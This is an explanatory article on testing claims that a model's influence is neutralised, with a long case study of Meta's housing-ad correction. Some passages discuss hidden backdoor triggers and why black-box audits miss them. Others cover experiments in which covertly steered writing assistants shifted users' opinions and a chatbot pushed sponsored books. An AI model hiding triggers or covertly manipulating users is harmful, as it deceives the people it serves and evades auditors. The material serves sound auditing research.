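# Evidence that a learned model's influence on a decision has been neutralised

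## What neutralising a model's influence means and how absence is tested

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Banks and insurers use such models to score applicants and set prices, and advertising platforms use them to choose who sees an advertisement. More than a billion people now put questions to language models, which produce text. Sometimes a model turns out to treat a group of people unfairly, or to contain a behaviour that its developer never intended. Somebody then has to fix the problem and show that the fix worked. A company may state that a correction cancels the bias, or a developer may report that a hidden behaviour is gone.

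A claim that a model's influence has been neutralised is a claim of absence, which is harder to support than a claim of presence. One clearly biased decision shows that a bias exists, but a single fair decision doesn't rule one out. Testing a claim of absence requires first specifying what is supposed to be absent and how small a remainder would be acceptable.

### Influence, removal and offset

A factor's influence on a decision is how the decision changes when the factor is altered or removed. The factor may be an input, such as an applicant's postcode. It may also be a batch of training data, a behaviour stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the whole model, when a person makes the final decision after seeing its advice.

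The definition requires comparing the actual decision with a reference decision, the one the same process would have reached without the influence. Usually nobody has observed this reference decision. Suppose a bank's model gives a woman a credit score of 62, and an analyst wants to know what her sex contributed. The reference could be the score the model gives to the same application with the sex changed, or the score from another model trained without any information about sex. These two scores can differ, so a claim of neutralisation means little unless the person making it says which reference they are using.

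There are two ways to neutralise an influence. Removal stops the factor from acting on the decision. An offset leaves the factor in place and adds a correction meant to cancel its effect, as Meta did when it corrected the skewed audiences of its housing ads. An offset works only while the correction matches the influence, and it may stop matching when the population changes or the developer retrains the model. Removal does not depend on this match, though the factor can affect the decision again by another route. The influence that remains after either is the residual influence, and the tolerance is the largest residual influence that still counts as neutralised.

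A factor's direct influence on a decision is the effect it has while every other input stays fixed. Its total influence also includes effects that pass through other inputs. A lender that deletes sex from its application form removes that field's direct influence. But if the model still reads employment history, and women in the data have more career breaks, some of the total influence remains. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, therefore count a feature as forgotten only when its direct and indirect effects are both negligible.

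### Averages that hide changes

Suppose a model adds 5 points to the scores of half the applicants and takes 5 points from the rest. The signed average of its influence is zero, but the absolute average, which ignores the direction of each change, is 5. Offsets are prone to this pattern because a correction can restore a group's average while changing the scores of different people from those the bias affected.

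In real data, models with similar accuracy often get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined claims that compressing a language model (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory) leaves its performance unchanged. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 school mathematics problems, and their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points. However, 9.12% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.54% were wrong in the first and right in the second, so the versions disagreed about correctness on 17.66% of the problems. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons, but across 1,707 further comparisons from public records, the share of answers whose correctness changed was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. The two accuracies were identical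 in 145 of these further comparisons, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

The appropriate average depends on the claim. The signed average may be enough if a platform promises that an audience as a whole has the right composition, but a promise to each applicant requires the absolute average. Many language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently, so their outputs show some absolute change even when nothing has influenced them. The analyst therefore has to measure how much the outputs vary between identical runs before attributing the remaining change to the factor.

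### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers usually report an absence by running a significance test and finding no significant effect. The test produces a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value shows only that the data are compatible with zero effect, and they may be just as compatible with a large one.

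Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of heart rates in two small groups of people. The comparison has a p-value of 0.28, but the data cannot rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, so they are inconclusive and do not show that heart rate was the same. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues point out in *Replication of null results* (2024) that researchers can nearly always obtain a non-significant result by making the sample small enough. A firm that wants to show its model is fair therefore has an incentive to test it on too little data. Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a difference far too small to matter will be significant.

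More data alone does not solve this. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that tests of this family cannot establish an effect of exactly zero. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists methods that can favour zero over a stated alternative, including Bayes factors and likelihood ratios. Most practical claims, though, require only that the residual influence lie within the tolerance, which an ordinary sample can show.

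### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The analyst assumes that the influence is at least as large as the tolerance and asks whether the data contradict this. The standard procedure, known as two one-sided tests, comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets it out for machine learning. With a tolerance δ, the analyst computes two numbers:

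T₋ = (estimate + δ) / standard error

T₊ = (estimate − δ) / standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. A large T₋ is evidence against an influence below −δ, and a strongly negative T₊ is evidence against one above δ. With a large sample and the usual 5% level, the model passes if T₋ is above 1.645 and T₊ is below −1.645.

If a model's estimated influence is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1, then for a tolerance of 3 points, T₋ is 3.5 and T₊ is −2.5, and the model passes. For a tolerance of 1 point, they are 1.5 and −0.5, and it fails. The 90% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, leads to the same decisions. It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. It runs from about −1.1 to 2.1, which is within −3 to 3 but not within −1 to 1. An ordinary significance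 test on these data gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the result could be reported as "no significant difference" in both cases.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes an audit procedure for insurers and lenders with three verdicts. A model passes if the interval lies wholly within the tolerance and fails if it lies wholly outside. Otherwise the verdict is insufficient information, which is neither a pass nor a failure and should lead to more data collection. The example with a tolerance of 1 point would receive this third verdict. If the estimate stayed at 0.5, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.3 for the model to pass, which would take roughly eleven times as much data. Under this rule the firm has to demonstrate compliance, so a small sample no longer works in its favour.

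The result then depends on the tolerance. Drug regulators have a settled standard, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of the new drug to the old to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. For pricing models, Huang and Hooker take a price gap of 5% from a draft regulation in Colorado, and a ratio of 0.80 between groups from the usual standard for adverse impact. Where no such standard exists, Lakens suggests that researchers use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is workable in psychology, but it would be a poor rule for a company under investigation, because the company could get a wider tolerance by testing less.

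Setting the tolerance in advance matters just as much, because someone who has seen the interval can always choose a tolerance wide enough to contain it. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical tolerance declared in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest tolerance that the data would support, which in the example above is 0.5 + 1.645, or about 2.1 points. This stops the researcher from choosing a convenient tolerance, though somebody still has to decide whether 2.1 points is small enough.

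Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases needed. For the two compressed models that disagreed on 17.66% of problems, Singh calculates that a test with a tolerance of 2 percentage points would need 2,730 problems, nearly three times the number in the experiment. Even this is probably too low, because the calculation aims for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero but allows for an error at only one of the two boundaries. Lakens gives a formula that allows for both, which raises the requirement to about 3,800.

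The test result also depends on calculating the standard error correctly. Pricing algorithms are usually deterministic, meaning that the same customer profile always gets the same price, and Huang and Hooker show that the textbook formula for the standard error is then wrong in an unpredictable direction. They reanalysed premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois had quoted for one standard driver in different zip codes. Their test for whether a rating variable is standing in for race flagged none of the insurers when they used the textbook formula. With the corrected formula, it found a statistically significant effect for all 34, and for 16 the effect was also above the size they had set as substantial. Huang and Hooker treat the exercise as an illustration because the data describe neighbourhoods, not individual customers.

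### Zero findings and rare triggers

Some influences do not shift an average. A model may misbehave on only a few inputs, in which case an auditor counts failures. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate p may still be above zero. The largest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the one at which all n tests would pass 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

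Zero failures in 30 tests therefore allow a failure rate as high as about 9.5%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to draw harmful answers from a language model. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, draws a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one answer in 174.

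The bound assumes that the tests are independent, but sets of prompts rarely are, because their writers produce many variants from a few templates. In Kaur's worked example, groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduce the effective number of tests to about 0.29 of the actual number. The 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent tests, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%. A clean run also doesn't show how the model behaves on inputs unlike those tested. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This difference from real messages need not be a fault in a benchmark that imitates attackers, but applying its results to ordinary use requires a further argument.

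Random testing is least effective at finding a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called a trigger. If a share ε of inputs contains the trigger, the probability that m random inputs include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. An auditor who wants a 95% chance needs about three million inputs, according to the formula in Srivastava (2026), *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.

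A trigger too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators sent. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a service that answers 100 million queries would receive it about a hundred times. A person who planted the trigger can also use it at will.

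Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not necessarily help an auditor find a trigger. Srivastava proves this for a worst case, in which triggers are scattered over the possible inputs as if at random and every query has the same chance of finding one. Real triggers may be a name, a date or a political subject, and an auditor who suspects the right subject needs far fewer than three million attempts. Questioning alone therefore cannot guarantee that an auditor will find a trigger, though a lucky or well-informed search still might.

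### Positive controls

A test can also give a clean result because it would miss the influence even if it were present. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of the test raises an alarm about a model that has the problem, and q₀ the chance that it raises an alarm about a model that does not. According to Kaur's formula, a clean result from n independent runs multiplies the odds that the problem is present by ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one clean run cuts the odds to a ninth. If the two chances are equal, the factor is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence, however many runs the auditor makes. The auditor can estimate q₁ by running the test on a positive control, a case where the influence is known to be present.

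*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) shows how much this step matters. Lorup used a language model that plays two roles. A proposer works on a problem in a private scratchpad and then makes a public statement, and a verifier reads the statement and reasons in its own scratchpad. In the masked version of the model, the verifier cannot read the proposer's scratchpad directly. The unmasked version lacks this block, so it serves as the positive control.

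In one test, Lorup planted random strings and absurd claims in the proposer's scratchpad and checked whether the verifier repeated them. The verifier repeated them 0% of the time in the masked version, but also 0% of the time in the unmasked version, where it could see the planted text. Models trained to follow instructions tend to ignore irrelevant nonsense, so the test could not have detected access in either version. An earlier test, which counted short runs of text that the two roles had in common, overstated leakage. Its leakage figure for the masked version was 84%, largely because two roles that solve the same problem write down the same equations.

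The test that worked was a counterfactual one. Lorup replaced the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from another problem, kept the public statement and the verifier's text exactly as they were, and measured whether the model now found the verifier's text less probable. In symbols, the influence is

Δ = ℓ(replaced) − ℓ(original)

where ℓ is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the verifier's text, and p is the probability the model gives to each token. By this measure the private reasoning influenced the later text in 54.4% of cases in the unmasked version and 13.6% in the masked one. The rate counts only the cases in which the replacement made the text less probable, so it is a signed measure and would miss effects in the other direction.

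This test was flawed at first because replacement reasoning of a different length moves all the later text to new positions, which alone can change the probabilities. After Lorup matched the lengths exactly, the influence in the masked version was 25.3% from proposer to verifier and 2.0% in the reverse direction. The block had stopped the direct influence, and the 25.3% came from an indirect route. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, carry traces of the private reasoning into the public statement, which the verifier is allowed to read.

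To check this explanation, Lorup also cut the connections from the private reasoning to the public statement, and the difference fell to exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. Lorup notes that the zero partly follows from the setup, since a text with no remaining path to the verifier cannot affect it. The control still confirms that the indirect influence had travelled through those connections, at least in this one model design.

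### Access and kinds of evidence

The tests an auditor can run depend on the auditor's access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries and outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code and data from the model's development. Black-box access is enough for a behavioural audit, which judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. It is also enough for many counterfactual tests, which compare outputs on paired cases that differ only in the factor under test and what follows from it. Lorup's version of the counterfactual test also needs the probabilities the model assigns to words. Evidence from inside a model generally requires white-box access. With it, an auditor can train a probe, a small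 classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or perform an ablation, which deletes or overwrites some activations to see whether the output changes.

Black-box evidence is still useful when an auditor has more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because outputs show what the system does in practice. A probe reading lacks that assurance, and like any other test it needs a positive control. Srivastava measures a probe's quality as the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it does not flag, minus 1. The number of samples an auditor needs grows with the inverse square of this figure, so a probe with a quality of 0.2 needs 25 times as many as a perfect one. At zero the probe is no better than guessing, and no number of samples will help. To measure a probe's quality,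 an auditor needs examples where the hidden behaviour is known to be active.

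## Meta's correction of skewed housing ads

Meta's correction of its housing ads is an offset that outsiders could test only with black-box access. In August 2018 an official of the US housing department filed a complaint alleging that Facebook's advertising system broke the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department sued Meta and settled with it on 21 June 2022, and a federal court in New York entered the settlement on 27 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, describes the suit as the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act.

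The lawsuit concerned both targeting and delivery. Advertisers choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then determine which of those people see the ad. Meta agreed to withdraw a targeting tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and it kept its ban on targeting options that describe protected characteristics. Delivery was harder to fix because, as Meta (2023) acknowledged, people's interests and activity can affect how ads are distributed among demographic groups even without such options. Deleting sex and race from the ranking model's inputs would leave this indirect influence in place.

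Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta kept the ranking model and promised to build a Variance Reduction System, which would bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer to the audience that could have seen it. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time. It denied wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability.

### How the system adjusts bids

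Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The system works by changing a housing ad's bid. The formula comes from Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own technical paper:

total bid = advertiser bid × multiplier + quality bid

The advertiser bid is what showing the ad is worth to the advertiser, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience. A multiplier of 1 does not change the auction. If women are underrepresented among the people who have seen an ad, the system is designed to raise the bid for users who are probably women and lower it for other users. Meta's engineers used past auctions to set the size of each adjustment. The upward multiplier moves an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one moves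 it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The program that chooses between these steps never receives a user's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the user, which Meta derives from click data without demographic fields, and an indication of which groups have seen too little or too much of the ad. Engineers trained it in a simulator, rewarding each raised bid that showed an ad to an underserved group. It can earn this reward only if the summary carries information about sex and race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those attributes directly. The same is likely true of other corrections of this kind, because they have to track an influence to cancel it.

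In a two-week experiment, Meta compared ads with and without the correction. The share of ads whose audience was off by more than 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. When the system could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% for sex and 30% for race. Both versions had done better in the simulator, where the full system achieved reductions of 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the demands of running the system live and to the simulator's imperfect copy of real auctions. These are all relative reductions, so they do not show how many ads were badly skewed without the correction.

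### The baseline and the variance formula

The settlement's reference is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. For a group g, such as women:

eligible ratio(g) = all ads shown to eligible users in g / all ads shown to all eligible users

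delivery ratio(g) = showings of this ad to g / all showings of this ad

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|

The sum runs over men and women for sex, and over African American, Hispanic, White and other users for race. This "variance" is the smallest share of impressions (showings of the ad) that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match, not the statistical variance. If men received 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, against an eligible ratio of 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero.

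Timmaraju and colleagues chose this baseline partly because it doesn't depend on how the ranking model treats the ad, and partly because targeting still reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach. The baseline also makes it unnecessary to estimate whom an unbiased ranking model would have chosen, though that audience might differ from the eligible one. If the women in an audience were more interested in a particular flat, an unbiased model could still show it to more women, and the formula would count this as skew. A variance of zero therefore shows that an ad's audience has the agreed composition, but not that sex and race no longer affect who sees it.

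The baseline also depends partly on Meta's algorithms. Suppose an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but over the past month Meta showed the women 60% of all the ads that the audience saw. The eligible ratio is then 40% men and 60% women. If a housing ad reaches the same 40/60 split, its variance is zero, although it would be 10% if the baseline counted people instead of ads. Women may have seen more ads because they spent more time on the platform, in which case the weighting is arguably reasonable. But any skew in overall ad delivery would also enter the baseline, and the correction would preserve it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, recommends that the goals for this kind of system be independent of earlier ad delivery.

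### The targets and the reviewer

The parties agreed on the tolerance in a joint letter to the court in January 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, 2023). It consists of a limit on each ad's variance and a minimum share of ads that must meet that limit, which the parties call coverage. By the end of 2023, 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Coverage targets were lower for a stricter 5% limit. For the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions, the final targets at the 10% limit were 90.2% for sex and 80.1% for estimated race.

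Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The table gives the coverage in three periods for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, as reported in Guidehouse's first review and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

| Limit on variance | To April 2023: target / result | May–August 2023: target / result | May–August 2024: target / result |
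|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 87.2% / 94.5% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% / 81.6% | 79.1% / 89.1% | 84.5% / 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% / 77.2% | 76.1% / 81.0% | 81.0% / 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% / 56.7% | 57.5% / 61.6% | 61.0% / 68.8% |

Meta met every target in these periods, but the 10% limit is fairly loose. The 40/60 ad in the example passes, although men saw it two-thirds as often as women, a ratio well below the usual adverse-impact standard of 0.80. Under the 5% limit, the widest split allowed against an even baseline is 45/55, a ratio of 0.82, but Meta could meet its target for race with nearly four in ten ads over that limit.

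The parties set these targets before the reporting periods began, but Meta was to propose them and had spent the previous months showing the Department how the system performed in tests. The targets may therefore reflect what the system could achieve more than what level of skew would be harmless. The Department also released Meta from the claims in the lawsuit on the day the system went live, before anyone had verified a result.

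For each ad, Guidehouse received the total impressions seen by each group in the eligible audience, the ad's own impressions by group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. It recomputed the variance and coverage and matched Meta's figures exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse did not have data on individual users for the reporting periods, and because of storage limits, Meta kept the full eligible audience only briefly before sampling it. The settlement let the reviewer ask Meta for more information only if it was needed to verify the compliance metrics. If the two could not agree on what was needed, taking the dispute to the court was up to Meta and the Department, not the reviewer.

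To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse built an artificial dataset and had Meta run its process on it. Meta's sampling introduced no demographic bias in choosing users, but the sample size affected the result. In the 2023 exercise, 39.2% of the artificial ads were within the 5% limit by race when Guidehouse used the entire eligible audience, and 43.6% were when it used Meta's samples. The samples therefore overstated the result by 4.4 percentage points, while Meta exceeded the corresponding real target in that period by 4.1 points. The artificial ads were not a copy of the real ones, so the error cannot simply be subtracted from Meta's real result. Guidehouse accepted the sampling because the parties' agreement provided for it and the samples met conventional size standards. By mid-2024, Meta's margin over this target had grown to 7.8 points.

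Meta doesn't know its users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and zip codes with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method. Guidehouse found that coverage was sensitive to how certain an estimate must be before Meta assigns a user to a group. It considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable because other institutions use it. Mistakes in these estimates tend to hide skew. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two groups and the method puts a fifth of each into the other, whether or not they see the ad. Every measured difference then shrinks to 60% of its true size, so an ad with a true variance of 15% would appear to have 9% and pass.

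Both parties described the outcome as a success. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in a January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that the system would substantially reduce the variances. Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke promised to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements", which goes well beyond the agreed targets. In Meta's public account, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) cites the reviewer's findings as confirmation that the system met the agreed standards. Those findings concern only ads to which the correction applied, with no uncorrected ads for comparison, so they could not show how much of the good coverage was due to the correction.

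### An independent test with paired ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, made that comparison from outside Meta, using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran two copies of each ad and declared only one as a housing ad, so that only that copy received the correction, which Meta applies to every ad declared as housing. They used ads that weren't about housing because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

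The researchers chose six ads that seemed likely to produce a skew: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. For each ad, they ran three pairs to measure skew by race and three to measure skew by sex, 36 pairs in all. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from some regions and White voters from others, then inferred race from region.

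All 18 uncorrected ads had a variance by race above 10%. All 18 corrected ads were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. The uncorrected ads serve as a positive control. The evidence on sex is weaker because the uncorrected ad was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, which left little to correct. Unlike Meta's own figures, the race result relies on voter records and regions, so it cannot be a by-product of errors in Meta's race estimates.

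The two copies of an ad ran on separate audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other. They may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers, which is one reason for repeating each test three times. The measured effect would also include any other changes the housing label makes to delivery.

The corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The two figures largely measure the same effect, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

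Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to employment and credit ads in October 2023, without publishing any targets. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair product ad, again on three audiences. Black users received 43–44% of the ad's impressions when it was declared as a housing ad, compared with 60–65% when it carried no declaration. They still received 55–60% when it was declared as an employment or credit ad, and its variance stayed above 10%. The test was small and used a single ad, but it suggests that a correction verified in one market may do much less in another, even when the company describes the two in the same terms.

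### The estimated baseline

The main weakness of the independent test is its baseline. Only Meta can calculate the eligible ratio, since it depends on how many ads each user saw in the past month. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected ads themselves, assuming the correction works as intended. The estimate was 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women.

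The procedure is partly circular because it compares the corrected ads with an average computed from those same ads. The ads will show a low variance whenever their compositions are similar, even if all of them are far from the true baseline. If the correction steered every ad to a composition 8 points away from that baseline, the average would move by the same 8 points and the results would not show the error.

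The hair product ad shows how much the result could depend on the baseline. Against a baseline of 42% Black, the uncorrected copies were off by 18 to 23 points and the corrected ones by 1 or 2. If the true baseline had been 50%, the uncorrected copies would have been off by 10 to 15 points and the corrected ones by 6 or 7. The correction would still have helped, but the corrected ads would have exceeded the 5% limit.

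Imana and colleagues offer a partial check. Their lists contained equal numbers from each group, but Meta could match some groups to user accounts more often than others. From the audience sizes Meta reported after matching, they estimated that the reachable audience was 43% Black and 57% White, and 45% men and 55% women. These figures do not depend on who saw the ads, and they are within a percentage point of the estimated baseline. However, they count each person once, whereas the settlement weights people by the number of ads they saw, so the check works if the groups saw roughly equal numbers of ads per person, which nobody outside Meta can confirm.

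Meta's own two-week experiment used the actual eligible ratios and also found a large reduction. Meta's results aren't independent, and the independent results rely on an estimated baseline, but the two tests agree on the direction of the effect despite their different weaknesses. Together they make it quite likely that the system reduced racial skew in housing ads relative to the settlement's baseline. Neither test can detect an error in that baseline, because a system that corrects toward the wrong baseline will pass any test that uses the same one.

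### Meeting the targets without the intended benefit

The settlement was meant to give people fair access to housing ads, and its targets are only a proxy for that. Imana and colleagues describe three ways Meta could meet the targets without improving access.

The formula counts impressions, the number of times an ad is shown, rather than the number of people who see it. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half of the impressions. The variance is then zero if the baseline is also half men and half women, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

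Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The target of 81% for race lets 19% of ads exceed the limit, and the terms don't stop Meta from choosing the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues took about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt 78.9% of impressions from the correction, compared with 19% if the ads were chosen at random. At the 5% limit, where 39% of ads may fail, leaving out the largest 39% would exempt 90.3% of impressions. The calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is as uneven as on political ads. There is no evidence that Meta has exempted the largest ads. Guidehouse could have checked, since it had the impression counts for every ad.

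The gap between two groups also closes when the better-served group sees fewer ads and the other gains nothing, which is known as levelling down. The settlement does not require total impressions to stay constant. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, the corrected copy reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost substantially without a corresponding gain in the other. This is plausible because, in the version that performed best in Meta's experiment, the system lowers every bid it does not raise.

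A test by Imana and colleagues indicates that the reach lost under Meta's correction came from its design and was not an unavoidable result of balancing the audience. They split the same $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In another 36 comparisons, this method reached more people than Meta's correction in the vast majority of cases for every group, at a lower cost per person. Ordinary advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

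The targets also leave out some kinds of discrimination. The lawsuit alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but the system measures only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi notes that it also does not cover combinations of the two. An ad shown only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers, could be split evenly between women and men and between Black and White users, even though no Black man or White woman saw it.

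### The end of court oversight

The joint letter set the settlement's term to end on 27 June 2026, and Meta's obligations and the court's power to enforce them lasted only until then. There is no known extension, early termination or closing assessment, so court oversight appears to have ended on schedule. The Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in November 2025, has no entry after January 2023.

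The public evidence ended much earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reviews, the last covering May to August 2024. The US Attorney's page for compliance news, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), dates from January 2025 and was unchanged a year later. Meta promised in December 2023 to post new reports as they came out, but its own page had no further update by July 2026. The settlement required Meta to report to the reviewer and the Department, not to the public, so later reviews may exist. The published reviews cover less than half of the 41 months between the system's launch and the end of the term.

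It is also unclear whether Meta still runs the correction. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, recorded in August 2026 that housing advertisers must still declare their ads and use restricted targeting (*Special Ad Category Self-Identification*). That rule governs what advertisers may choose, so it doesn't show whether Meta still adjusts bids. Because the correction never changed the ranking model, setting the multiplier back to 1 would bring the original skew back at once. An outsider could check for this by repeating the paired test, which would cost $1,440 for 36 pairs of ads at $20 an ad.

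## People who have already seen a model's advice

Someone who has read a model's advice may keep acting on it after a warning, a correction or the removal of the model. Nobody can switch off that influence the way Meta can switch off its ranking model's influence on the next housing ad. The reference decision is the one this person would have made without seeing the advice. Experimenters estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who never saw the advice. The difference that remains between the two groups' decisions after a remedy is the residual influence.

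### Warnings and debriefing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden prompts steered the suggestions towards the view that social media is good for society in one group's assistant, and towards the opposite view in another's. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's view. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

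That experiment measured the influence but didn't try to undo it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tried to undo it in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose autocomplete tool favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point more in favour of them, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Another group read the tool's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the information in the suggestions explains only part of the effect.

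The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions had been recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift towards the tool's view, while the control group did not shift. Most participants considered the tool reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. In the first experiment, even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the tool's view. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

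A warning also left most of a shopping chatbot's influence in place. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. When participants using the persuasive chatbot were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did.

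The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true benefit of the warning and label could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The warning may have reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but it did not neutralise it. Promotion with a warning still added 28.7 points compared with neutral listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 35.

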